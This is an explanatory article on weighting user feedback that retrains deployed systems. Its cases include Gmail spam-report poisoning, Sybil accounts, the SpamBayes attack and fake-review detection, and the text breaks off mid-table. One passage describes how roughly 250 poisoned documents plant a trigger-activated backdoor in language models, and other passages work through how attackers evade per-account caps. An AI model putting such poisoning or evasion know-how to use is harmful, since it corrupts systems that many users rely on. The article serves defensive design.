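# How speed, source diversity and account history should govern what deployed AI systems learn from their users

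## How user feedback changes a deployed model, and what can be weighted

Many AI systems keep changing after release because of what people do with them. Companies retrain chatbots on conversations and ratings, music services adjust their recommendations based on plays and skips, and assistants save notes about their users. Deployment feedback is anything users do with a released system that later changes it. Users give some of this feedback deliberately, through star ratings or abuse reports, but much of it comes from actions they don't intend as feedback, such as skipping a song or sending an irritated follow-up message.

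An operator who learns from the public has to decide how much each input counts. Most inputs come from honest people, but some come from people who want the system to go wrong in a particular way, and the two kinds often look alike when they arrive. The operator usually has circumstantial evidence, though: how fast inputs are arriving, how many separate sources they come from, and what the sending account has done before. The operator can use this evidence to set the influence of an input or account, meaning how much it changes what the system later does. The harm from a mistake depends on how the input enters the system.

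### Three routes into the system

One way user feedback can change a deployed model is by changing its weights, the numbers (billions in a large language model) that training adjusts and that determine the model's responses. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

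Ratings like these can serve for preference tuning, which makes responses people rated well more likely and those they rated badly less likely, and which can carry one user's votes into a model that serves everyone. Training can also do without ratings. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used nothing but users' next messages. Their method takes a response the user has already answered, shows the model that answer, and recomputes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in the original response. The training signal for a token is

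log P(token | conversation, user's next message) − log P(token | conversation)

where both probabilities also take into account the tokens that came before it. If a user asked for a bare yes or no and then complained about getting a sentence, the superfluous words become less probable in the light of the complaint, and training pushes them down. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the model Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's responses. An ordinary grumble is thus a usable training input. Whether it is a good one is less clear: *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) starts from the observation that a single user message may imply several changes, each right only under certain conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change at all.

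A change to shared weights reaches everyone who uses the new version, and can do so quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor updates its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, converts users' reactions into reward signals, and adjusts all the weights. The updated model must then pass a set of tests, called a release gate, before it replaces the old one. The cycle takes about five hours.

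Changes to a model's weights are hard to undo because training spreads each conversation's effect across the weights and leaves no separate entry to delete. Under the policy in Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a chat the user deletes stays out of future training but remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained. An operator who later discovers bad inputs can return to an earlier version, which also discards what the model has since learned from honest feedback, or retrain without the bad inputs.

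User feedback also changes recommenders and ranking systems, which score items by how likely a person is to play, buy or watch them. Operators refit these systems to recent behaviour. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), by engineers at the streaming service Yandex Music, describes how the service does this. A stream processor groups each listener's plays, skips and likes into sessions over a window of at least 15 minutes, discards suspected fraud and bots, and passes the rest to a trainer, which sends out a new model for all listeners every 10 minutes. Yandex Music also keeps a profile of each listener's last 72 hours, with at most 1,000 events. The model uses this profile to choose the listener's next tracks. The profile also goes into the training samples, so it helps shape the shared model.

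How easily an operator can reverse a refit depends on what the refit produced. An average star rating is a sum divided by a count, so the operator can remove the fraudulent ratings and recalculate the average exactly. A neural recommender such as Yandex's stores what it learned in its weights, so reversing a refit is as hard as it is for a language model.

The remaining route, memory, does not change the weights. The assistant saves a note, such as "prefers short answers", and uses it in later conversations with the same person. Memories belong to one account, and OpenAI does not let users transfer them, even within a shared business workspace. Samir Ahmed, who leads personalization at OpenAI, told Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that users can delete any memory in the settings. That makes memory the easiest route to reverse, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in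 ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user has to delete both. If a user with a personal account has left the relevant setting on, OpenAI may also use remembered information to improve its models, so a private note can still change the weights and affect other users.

### Speed, sources and history

"Speed" can mean arrival velocity or update delay. Arrival velocity is the number of inputs of a kind that come in per unit of time, from one account or about one target. A burst is a sudden rise in arrival velocity about one target. Update delay is the time between an input's arrival and the moment it changes the system for others. The operator chooses the update delay, while arrival velocity depends on the senders. If a spam filter receives five hundred reports about one company in an hour, the arrival velocity is high whether the filter learns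 from them that evening or next month.

The update delay is all the time an operator has to notice a burst of feedback and investigate it before the model learns from it. At Yandex Music the delay is 45 minutes at the median and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. Automatic filters can act within that time, but a person who examines the burst the next morning can only repair its effects. Commercial pressure favours even shorter delays. *Monolith* (2022), an account of a recommender in production, concluded that the interval between updates should be as short as possible for the best model performance. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reported cutting the delay from more than 20 minutes to under a second by training on the same machines that serve the recommendations. The gain in accuracy over earlier update methods was between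 0.04% and 0.24%. That gain may well be worthwhile on a large platform, but a delay of under a second leaves no time for inspection.

Source diversity is the number of independent sources that support an input. Accounts that act alike count as fewer sources than there are accounts. Account history is an account's age, past activity, and record of being right or honest. An operator can use that history to compute a reputation, a score that sets how much the account's next input counts. Both measures depend on provenance, the record of which account, channel or document an input came from and the steps it passed through. Keeping that record has a drawback. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) points out that an operator who wants to limit each person's contribution must keep identifiers that it could otherwise remove from the data.

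### A rule for weighting

Most of the schemes in use combine a few simple parts, which fit into one expression:

share of account i = wᵢ × min(nᵢ, c) ÷ Σⱼ [wⱼ × min(nⱼ, c)]

Here nᵢ is the number of inputs that account i sends in a period, c is the per-account cap, wᵢ is the account's reputation weight, and the sum runs over all accounts. The formula caps each account's count before multiplying it by the weight. If the weight came first, an account with a weight of 0.1 could offset the discount by sending ten times as many inputs.

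A cap on each user's influence can be gradual. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommended either limiting the number of examples each user can contribute or letting the weights decay as the number grows, based on experience defending services such as Gmail against mass reports. If each report from an account counts half as much as the one before, that account's reports can never count for more than two full reports.

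Privacy researchers arrived at the same technique for a different purpose. *Differential privacy* guarantees that a result barely depends on any one person's data, which requires limiting each person's contribution. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) addresses how to keep as many records as possible while linking no user to more than b of them, where b can differ between users. This is harder when a record belongs to several people, because it counts toward each person's limit.

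Weight can be based on something other than good behaviour. *Anduin* (2026), a reputation system for marketplaces where software agents trade, bases a buyer's weight on the buyer's recent payments to a provider. To inflate that weight, an attacker has to spend money with a provider they don't control.

### One attacker against 1,000 honest accounts

Suppose that 1,000 honest accounts send a spam filter 2 reports each, and that one attacker's account sends 500 reports calling a certain kind of spam legitimate. The attacker is poisoning the filter, which means deliberately supplying inputs so that the system learns something its operator does not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Attackers can also report honest content as abusive so that the system penalises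 it. The table shows what happens as the operator adds rules and the attacker adapts.

| Situation | Attacker's weighted inputs | All weighted inputs | Attacker's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No limits | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| Cap of 5 per account | 5 | 2,005 | 0.25% |
| Attacker splits the reports over 100 accounts | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
| New accounts get a weight of 0.1 | 50 | 2,050 | 2.4% |
| Attacker waits until the accounts have aged | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |
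| Accounts that act alike count as one | 5 | 2,005 | 0.25% |
| Attacker varies the accounts' behaviour enough to pass as independent | 500 | 2,500 | 20% |

A per-account cap restrains a person only if that person has one account. Multiple accounts secretly run by one party are called Sybil accounts, a term from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, a paper on peer-to-peer networks. Such networks guard against faulty members by giving the same job to several of them, which fails if one party controls them all. *The Sybil Attack* showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. A company that requires users to log in is a central authority of a sort, but it typically vouches only for an email address or a phone number. Caps also stimulate the supply of false identities. Bursztein named the widespread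 use of rate limits as a major driver of the black markets that sell accounts and IP addresses.

The rules do raise the price of an attack, and the formula gives the amount. If honest accounts contribute a total weight H, an attacker who wants a share s needs

k = s × H ÷ ((1 − s) × w × c)

accounts. For a 20% share against a weight of 2,000, with a cap of 5, that comes to 100 accounts at full weight and 1,000 at a weight of 0.1. Lowering the cap to 2 would cost the honest accounts in this example nothing, since none of them sends more, and would raise the attacker's need from 100 full-weight accounts to 250. The discount for new accounts is a weaker obstacle than it looks, because the attacker can pay in waiting instead of in accounts, and someone who already holds a stock of old accounts pays neither.

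Operators can also discount similar accounts by degrees instead of counting them all as one. A standard result in survey statistics is that n reports with a correlation of ρ between them carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 1, the attacker's 100 accounts count as a single account. At 0.05 they count as about 17, which gives the attacker a share of roughly 4%, and at zero they count in full. To gain influence, the attacker therefore has to vary the reports' times, wording and targets until the measured correlation falls.

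A small share of the training data can also have a large effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that contained a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger phrase does. Here the behaviour was producing gibberish. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, but did not succeed with 100. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows the main run, success again depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The cap's effect on this type of attack therefore depends on the total number of examples it allows over time. At 5 examples a week, one account could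 place 250 in 50 weeks.

### What the discounts cost honest users

Each of these rules also reduces the influence of some honest users. If 200 of the 1,000 honest accounts are new and each gets a weight of 0.1, they make up a fifth of the honest accounts but hold only 2.4% of the honest accounts' influence, the same share to which this discount reduced the attacker's new accounts. Similarly, if 100 honest people from a small language community report the same mistranslation on the same afternoon, their reports look like a burst from accounts that act alike. If the operator counts them as one account, their share drops from 10% to under 0.3%. The first people to report a new fault are also few by definition. A cap limits people who have an unusually large amount to report. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* warns that cutting off the tail of a distribution, where the data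 may be most anomalous or interesting, introduces significant bias.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) gives a reason to think that some of this burden is unavoidable, at least for newcomers. It models a large population whose members meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. Each player gains 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat, while a lone cheat gains 2 and the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, players can treat every newcomer well and punish only those who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, this fails because cheats can return as newcomers. Players can still cooperate if newcomers accept bad treatment for a while, and Friedman and Resnick proved that, once players make even occasional mistakes, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation. A low starting weight places a similar burden on new accounts. The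 paper considers two alternatives. An entry fee lets newcomers be trusted at once but excludes people who would gain little from taking part. A certificate could instead give each person a single pseudonym per community, unconnected to their real name. This would make a per-account cap a per-person cap, provided that someone can be trusted to issue only one certificate to each person.

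## Spam filters: mass reports to Gmail and the limits on each reporter

Gmail has learned from its users' reports since at least 2006. A user can click "Report Spam" on a message in the inbox or "Not Spam" on one in the spam folder, and either click affects how Gmail treats similar mail sent to other people. In *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, Gmail product manager Kumaran (2022) called this feedback "key" to the filtering.

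*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, describes two uses for the clicks. They count toward a score for the domain or IP address that sent the message, and they give a learning algorithm examples from which it infers new rules. The score rates senders, so it differs from a reputation that sets how much a user's reports count.

*Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes an early version of the score. Gmail first authenticates the sending domain, so that spammers can't exploit another domain's reputation. It then rates the domain from 0 (all spam) to 100 (no spam), using both users' reports and the filter's own past decisions. *Gmail's spam filtering* (Metro, 2007), a summary of Taylor's paper, gives 5 and 80 as example thresholds. Gmail treats mail from domains scoring below 5 as spam and above 80 as legitimate, and a statistical filter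 decides about the rest. Gmail's creator quoted a passage that gives eBay's score as 98.2 in the blog post *Email blackmail is unnecessary* (Buchheit, 2007).

Since the score includes the filter's own decisions, a mistake can reinforce itself. Mail that lands in the spam folder lowers the domain's score, and the lower score sends more of its mail there. Taylor relied on users to correct such mistakes. If they disagreed with a domain's score of zero, they would unmark its messages and the score would rise. But Taylor and colleagues later acknowledged that many users rarely look in their spam folder.

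Missing reports also harm the filter's training. Users report only the filter's mistakes. If fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, and the operator treats every unreported message as legitimate, most copies enter the training data with the wrong label.

### Spam reported as "not spam"

Honest users send few "not spam" reports, so a spammer needs relatively few false ones to make up a large share of them. *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009) describes a large email provider that received about 1.5 million spam reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker there would have needed 375,000 false reports a day to supply a fifth of all spam reports, but only 7,500 to supply a fifth of all "not spam" reports.

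Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reported at least four large malicious attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the retrained filter would let more of their spam through. Bursztein attributed such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups, but did not publish how many accounts took part or whether any attempt changed what Gmail delivered.

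Other providers had faced the same tactic earlier. In 2010 Microsoft sued a Connecticut spammer for manipulating Hotmail's spam filters. According to Virus Bulletin (2010), an associate of the spammer argued that the mail couldn't be spam because many users had moved it from their junk folders to their inboxes. The spammer had apparently created those users' accounts for this purpose.

Attackers can also hijack real users' accounts and vote from them. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots were voting "not spam" from compromised accounts. Their detection method clustered accounts that behaved alike and found 1.1 million potentially compromised ones, while wrongly flagging 0.17% of honest accounts. An account's age would have been little help here, because the hijacked accounts came with the histories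 of their original owners.

### Caps, decaying weights and the market for accounts

Bursztein's first defence uses caps or decaying weights to keep a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. Bursztein did not specify a formula for the decay, and the choice matters. The table compares a cap of 5 with two decay rules. Under the first rule, each report counts 80% as much as the one before. Under the second, the second report counts half as much as the first, the third counts a third as much as the first, and so on.

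| Reports from one account | Total weight, cap of 5 | Total weight, 80% rule | Total weight, 1, ½, ⅓ … |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.8 |

The cap doesn't affect people who report occasionally, but it discards every report after a user's fifth, even if that user has found twenty real spam messages. The 80% rule still gives that user's later reports some weight, though it slightly discounts everyone who reports more than once. The last rule has no ceiling, but its total grows so slowly that 500 reports count for less than 7.

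When weights decay, an attacker gains by splitting reports over more accounts, even if each account stays below the cap. Under the 80% rule, 500 reports have a combined weight of 336 if 100 accounts send five each, but the full 500 if 500 accounts send one each.

Attackers can buy the extra accounts on the black markets that Bursztein blamed on rate limits, and they can get more IP addresses by routing their traffic through other people's compromised computers. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs from registering, did not stop the supply of accounts. Taylor and colleagues described spammers who used programs to create thousands of accounts and sent the puzzles to people to solve. Some of these people were paid, while others solved the puzzles to reach other content, unaware that they were helping spammers.

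A limit on each account may achieve little when attackers can buy accounts. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship* describes how an unknown attacker flooded political conversations on Twitter after a Russian parliamentary election, using 25,860 fraudulent accounts to send 440,793 tweets. That is an average of about 17 tweets per account, low enough to pass a limit of 20. The attacker had acquired thousands of the accounts from a market that serves spammers, and used them through compromised machines around the world, which also weakens a limit per IP address. Tightening the limit on addresses would hurt honest people, since everyone in an office or university may share one.

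### Reporters with a record

None of these limits gives a report less weight for arriving in a burst, and doing so could cause harm in spam filtering. Spam itself comes in bursts, and honest reports surge along with it. Bursztein (2016) wrote in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* that a day with 40 times as many attacks as the day before is "not uncommon at all". According to Taylor and colleagues, the source and content of a phishing campaign can change hourly, so an operator who waits for the surge to pass may learn about a campaign that is already over. Acting on the first reports is safer if the operator knows which reporters have been right before.

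Zheleva and colleagues designed a scheme for this and tested it offline on a month of real reports. It treats nearly identical messages as one campaign and gives each user a trust score t between 0 and 1. When the combined trust of the trusted users who reported a campaign passes a threshold, the filter classifies the campaign as spam. Some of the first reporters then gain trust, and users who call the campaign "not spam" lose it:

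gain: t becomes t + α(1 − t)

loss: t becomes t − βt

A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses it with every wrong "not spam" report. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a new account needs 22 daily gains to reach a score of 0.9. One wrong report then drops the score to 0.09, and recovery takes another 21 days.

In a simulation where 15% of accounts were malicious, these settings kept every attacker out of the trusted group, but also 22% of honest users. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, all the honest users got in, and attackers made up 14% of the group, nearly their share of the population. The simulated attackers had a 70% chance of sending a false report. More patient attackers, who mostly reported correctly, got in even under the strict settings.

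On the real data, 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, reported 43.8% of the spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. Among campaigns that both groups reported, the trusted users' average response came at least a day before other users' for 35.6% and after it for only 6%. The 43.8% figure applies only if one trusted report is enough to label a campaign as spam. When Zheleva and colleagues required more than one, coverage dropped significantly, because few people report spam on any given day. Source diversity protects the filter from a single bad reporter, but here it removed much of the benefit of using trusted reports.

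### Testing the filter that training produces

Bursztein's other defences test the new classifier, so they can work even when the operator has failed to identify the bad reporters. In a dark launch, the operator runs the new classifier on the same mail as the old one and compares their decisions, but only the old one's decisions take effect. The operator can also try the new classifier on a fraction of the traffic or run it on past mail. Poisoning helps a spammer only if it changes the classifier's decisions, so a successful attack should show up in these tests. If the new classifier would deliver a type of mail that the old one blocks, engineers can examine the reports behind the change before anyone receives that mail.

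Comparing a new classifier with its predecessor doesn't require correct answers, which is a great advantage when nobody has labelled most of the messages. But without correct answers, the comparison can't distinguish damage from improvement. The two classifiers also disagree when the new one has rightly learned to accept a newsletter that the old one marked as spam.

Bursztein therefore added a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a new classifier must classify correctly before launch. It serves as a release gate, like the one Cursor uses for its coding model. User reports don't alter the collection, so an attacker can't change the standard by sending more of them. But the gate catches only the failures its makers thought to include, so a classifier that passes may still miss a new type of spam.

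### The attack on SpamBayes

In 2008, ten years before Bursztein's post, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a similar check on individual messages in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. Their attacker sends emails full of ordinary words and makes no false reports. The victim correctly labels the emails as spam and trains the filter on them, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam.

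SpamBayes gives each word w a score that compares its frequency in spam and in legitimate mail:

score(w) = (Sw ÷ S) ÷ (Sw ÷ S + Lw ÷ L)

S and L are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and Sw and Lw are the numbers that contain the word. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words toward a default value. It then combines up to 150 of a message's most informative word scores and classifies the message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

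Suppose the training set has 5,000 legitimate messages and 5,000 spam messages, and a word appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam messages. Before the adjustment for rare words, its score is 0.09. Adding 101 attack emails that contain the word raises the score to 0.83. A word that appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.52, because it was already in more messages before the attack.

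Nelson and colleagues used a training set of this size and filled the attack emails with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. When 101 of these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the emails were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. A cap on the number of messages would not account for their length, and a cap on reporters would not address the problem, because the emails were correctly reported as spam.

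Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, measures how much training on a message increases the filter's errors. Nelson and colleagues drew 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random. They trained one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the message in question, then compared their errors on the test messages. They did this for five draws and rejected the message if it increased errors by a large amount on average. The small training set helps because adding a single message to it has a visible effect. Each attack email reduced the filter's correct decisions on legitimate mail by at least 6.8, out of about 25, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced them by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every attack email and no ordinary spam.

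The test failed against a more selective attack. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a client from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees, so that the filter will block the bid. In an inbox of 5,000 messages, 300 attack emails changed the classification of 60% of the targeted messages, even though the attacker had guessed only 30% of their words. The test missed the damage because it used past mail, which bore too little resemblance to the future bid. A golden dataset has the same weakness unless it includes a message similar to the targeted one.

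The computation required is another obstacle to using this defence at Gmail's scale. Each candidate message requires several rounds of training, which is quick for a filter that counts words but would be impractical for a large neural network.

### False reports against rivals

A competitor can also do harm without such elaborate emails, by reporting honest content as abusive. Bursztein called this the weaponization of feedback and advised designers to assume it will happen to any feedback mechanism. One black-market post discussed how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. In 2017 a group on the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's score in Google's and Apple's app stores. If each rating came from a different real person, a per-account cap would have removed none of them.

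Bursztein's rule is that feedback should not trigger penalties directly. If a certain number of reports automatically triggers a penalty, anyone who can produce that number can impose it. The operator should instead assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other signals, which an attacker would then also have to fake. Bursztein also warned against assuming that whoever appears to benefit from abuse is responsible for it, because attackers have bought fake engagement for legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get its owner penalised.

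The trust scheme of Zheleva and colleagues is vulnerable to this kind of attack because users lose trust only for wrong "not spam" reports. Someone who reports everything as spam may lose nothing. In the main experiments, the threshold for classifying a campaign as spam was 0.2% of the number of trusted users. There were 34,803 trusted users, so 70 fully trusted accounts could block a rival's newsletter. Zheleva and colleagues recognised the danger for bulk mail, which some recipients want and others consider spam, and noted that subscribers could protect themselves by whitelisting the sender.

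Google's rules for bulk senders seem to come fairly close to a direct loop. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep the rate of spam reports below 0.1%. Higher rates hurt delivery, and rates of 0.3% or more hurt it further. For a newsletter with 10,000 counted messages a day, 10 reports reach the first threshold and 30 the second. A sender above 0.3% also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days, so a single day above that rate can leave a sender without this help for a week.

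A rival with a few dozen accounts on the mailing list might therefore do real damage. One obstacle is that the rate covers only messages delivered to the inboxes of "engaged" recipients, according to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*. Google does not define "engaged" there, but dormant accounts created for the attack would presumably not qualify. The rate can also fall to zero for a sender with a very bad record, because Gmail already puts most of the sender's mail in spam folders and few people see it in their inboxes to report it.

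### What Google discloses about present practice

Google now reviews spam reports with a language model it trained on phishing, malware and spam. In *Email scams surge over the holiday*, Wen (2024) wrote that the model blocks 20% more spam and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Reviewing that many reports could help Google check them on their merits instead of relying on their number. Wen did not explain what happens to a report that the model classifies as false, or whether it affects the reporter's later influence.

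Since November 2025, Gmail has been increasing temporary and permanent rejections of mail that fails its sender requirements. Senders may also see less of how Gmail rates them. Google's help page describes four grades of sender reputation, from bad to high, but the email company Mailgun reported in August 2026, in *How to Troubleshoot Gmail Deliverability With No Reputation Score*, that Gmail had retired the score. Gmail may still compute one internally.

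The same month brought an exception for political campaigns and committees. Google is making it easier for them to bypass Gmail's spam filters, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*. Campbell (2026) described this as a verification program in *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*. For these senders, identity can apparently outweigh the classification made by a filter that users' reports have helped to train.

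In these documents Google does not disclose any cap on reports per user, any rate at which reports lose weight over time, whether a reporter's past accuracy counts, or how long a click takes to affect other people's mail. Bursztein's list is advice to designers and does not confirm that Gmail uses every item. Some of the secrecy is deliberate, since spammers regularly send test messages to see what gets through. Taylor and colleagues gave the example of sorting Gmail's spam folder so that the least suspicious messages are easiest to find. Users could then rescue misfiled mail more quickly, but spammers could also see how close each test message had come to the inbox.

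## Online reviews: fake reviews, sudden bursts and account age

Gmail learns from millions of reports, but a product page may have only a few dozen reviews, so a handful of fakes can change what shoppers see. If 45 reviews average 4.1 stars, ten fake five-star reviews raise the average to 4.26. On a site that rounds to the nearest half star, the displayed rating rises from 4 stars to 4.5.

Researchers have tried to detect fake reviews by looking at how quickly reviews arrive, how varied the accounts posting them are, and what each account has done before. This is difficult mainly because nobody can be sure which reviews are fake. Most studies therefore check their results against a substitute, such as the opinions of human judges or the decisions of a site's own filter, and their accuracy figures are only as reliable as that substitute.

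### Bursts of reviews

Many reviewers have no history to examine. In *Review Spam Detection Via Temporal Pattern Discovery*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2012) found that more than 90% of the reviewers in their data had written only one review, so they studied how each product's reviews changed over time. According to *Temporal Opinion Spam Detection by Multivariate Indicative Signals*, their method tracks a product's average rating, its number of reviews, and the share of reviews from one-review accounts, then picks out periods when all three change at once. A seller who posts five-star reviews from throwaway accounts changes all three, while a price cut may bring in more reviews without moving the average rating. However, genuine reviews might also change all three if a product suddenly reaches a new audience that loves it.

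In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection* (2013), Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by looking at who takes part in a burst. To find bursts, they divided each product's timeline into two-week intervals and smoothed the review counts into a curve. A peak counted as a burst if its interval had more reviews than the product's average interval. They then extended the burst in both directions while the counts stayed above that average. They found 10,251 bursts in 210,761 Amazon reviews of software.

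Fei and colleagues assumed that the reviews in a burst tend to be of one kind. After a successful television commercial, most come from real customers, and during an attack, most are fake. Suspicion of one reviewer can therefore spread to others in the same burst. Each reviewer's starting score depended on how many of their reviews lacked Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label, which shows that the reviewer bought the item there. It also depended on how far their ratings differed from other people's, how similar their reviews were to one another, what share of their reviews fell in bursts, and how close together in time those burst reviews were.

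The method then repeatedly adjusted each reviewer's score using the other reviewers' scores until the scores settled. In the example settings, a reviewer who shared a burst with a spammer had a 0.4 likelihood of also being a spammer, a 0.35 likelihood of being a mixed case who writes both fake and honest reviews, and a 0.25 likelihood of being honest. These numbers are close together, so a single shared burst is weak evidence that a reviewer is a spammer.

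Of the 4,465 reviewers in bursts who had written more than one review, the method labelled 508 as spammers, 794 as honest and the other 71% as mixed. Three employees of an online shopping site then examined a sample of 50 reviewers labelled as spammers and 50 labelled as honest. On average, they judged 38 of the supposed spammers and only one of the supposedly honest reviewers to be spammers. This agreement is encouraging but not fully independent, because the researchers had told the judges to look for signs such as unusual posting activity.

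In one burst, a product received seven reviews between September 28 and October 10, 2007, nearly all of them favourable, and the method labelled six of the reviewers as spammers. Six of the seven had never posted a review with the "Verified Purchase" label. Six had also reviewed other products of the same brand at about the same time, some with identical text. The product's one-star reviews came later, at irregular intervals. Seven reviews in two weeks would hardly be suspicious on their own, but the burst helped the researchers decide where to look, and they found reasons for suspicion in the reviewers' other activity.

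### Accounts that act in lockstep

*CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, describes a system for catching sellers of Likes, the clicks that raise a Facebook Page's apparent popularity and spread its posts. The system looks for groups of accounts that repeatedly Like the same Pages, and ignores bursts of activity on a single Page. Fake and hijacked accounts are hard to get in large numbers, so a seller with many customers has to reuse them.

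CopyCatch flags a group if it meets three conditions:

- The group has at least n accounts.
- All of them have liked the same m or more Pages.
- For each of those Pages, all their Likes fell within a window of fixed length.

Beutel and colleagues illustrated the rule with 20 accounts, 5 Pages and a window of one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. Suppose the same 20 accounts all like a bakery's Page in the first week of January and a garage's Page in the second week of March. They don't meet the rule yet, but they will if they all like three more Pages, each within a single week. The five weeks can be months apart, so waiting between customers doesn't help the seller. In practice the system also catches accounts that match on most of the Pages, since otherwise each account could escape by skipping one.

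The system starts from one randomly chosen Like, because checking every possible group would take far too long on a network with over a billion users. It collects the accounts that liked the same Page at about the same time. It then finds other Pages that many of these accounts also liked close together in time, adjusts the time windows to fit, and collects the matching accounts again. After a few rounds, either a large group remains or the overlap has disappeared. Facebook ran thousands of these searches in parallel.

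The rule in effect limits the rate at which a group of accounts can add Likes. Without it, a seller with 1,000 accounts and 50 customers could deliver 50,000 Likes. Under the example settings, the seller can use all the accounts on the first four Pages but only 19 at a time on each of the other 46, for a total of 4,874 Likes. After that, each Page can gain fewer than three more a day. The seller could do better by using a different mixture of accounts for each customer. The size of that improvement depends on a graph theory problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that was still unsolved when Beutel and colleagues wrote their paper.

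Investigators at Facebook examined 22 randomly selected groups that the system had caught in February 2013, and found deceit behind every one. Only five groups involved fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the Likes in 13, and the rest came from other malware, stolen passwords or trickery. In most groups, then, the accounts probably belonged to real people who didn't know what was happening, and an age requirement would not have stopped them, as with the hijacked webmail accounts that voted "not spam". Facebook removed some of the accounts' Likes from the past month and barred them from liking Pages for the next month, which penalized some of the victims even though the rule had correctly identified the bad Likes.

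Reviews also come from people who rate many targets at known times, so the rule applies here too. *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2016) combined the timing of reviews with the tendency of some reviewers to post in bursts at the same time. One of the researchers worked at the Chinese review site Dianping.

### What Yelp's filter appeared to use

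Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, has filtered suspicious reviews since 2005. It keeps its algorithm secret but lets the public read the filtered reviews. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (2013), Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues used those reviews to work out what kind of evidence the filter relied on. They collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered about 14% of these reviews, and the researchers trained classifiers to predict which ones.

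Text alone is less useful for detecting fake reviews on Yelp than earlier research had suggested. In that research, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were paid a dollar each to invent favourable hotel reviews. A classifier that looked at pairs of adjacent words could tell these from real ones about 90% of the time. The same approach was right only 64% to 68% of the time on Yelp's reviews, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on the paid workers' fakes and tested on Yelp's did little better than chance. The paid workers had used noticeably different words from real guests, while the reviewers whom Yelp filtered mostly wrote like everyone else.

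Mukherjee and colleagues then tried five features of reviewers' behaviour: the most reviews they posted in one day, their share of positive ratings, the average length of their reviews, how far their ratings were from other people's, and the greatest similarity between any two of their reviews. These features alone were about 83% accurate. Adding the text of the reviews raised accuracy to 85% for hotels and 86% for restaurants.

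| Evidence available to the classifier | Hotels | Restaurants |
|---|---:|---:|
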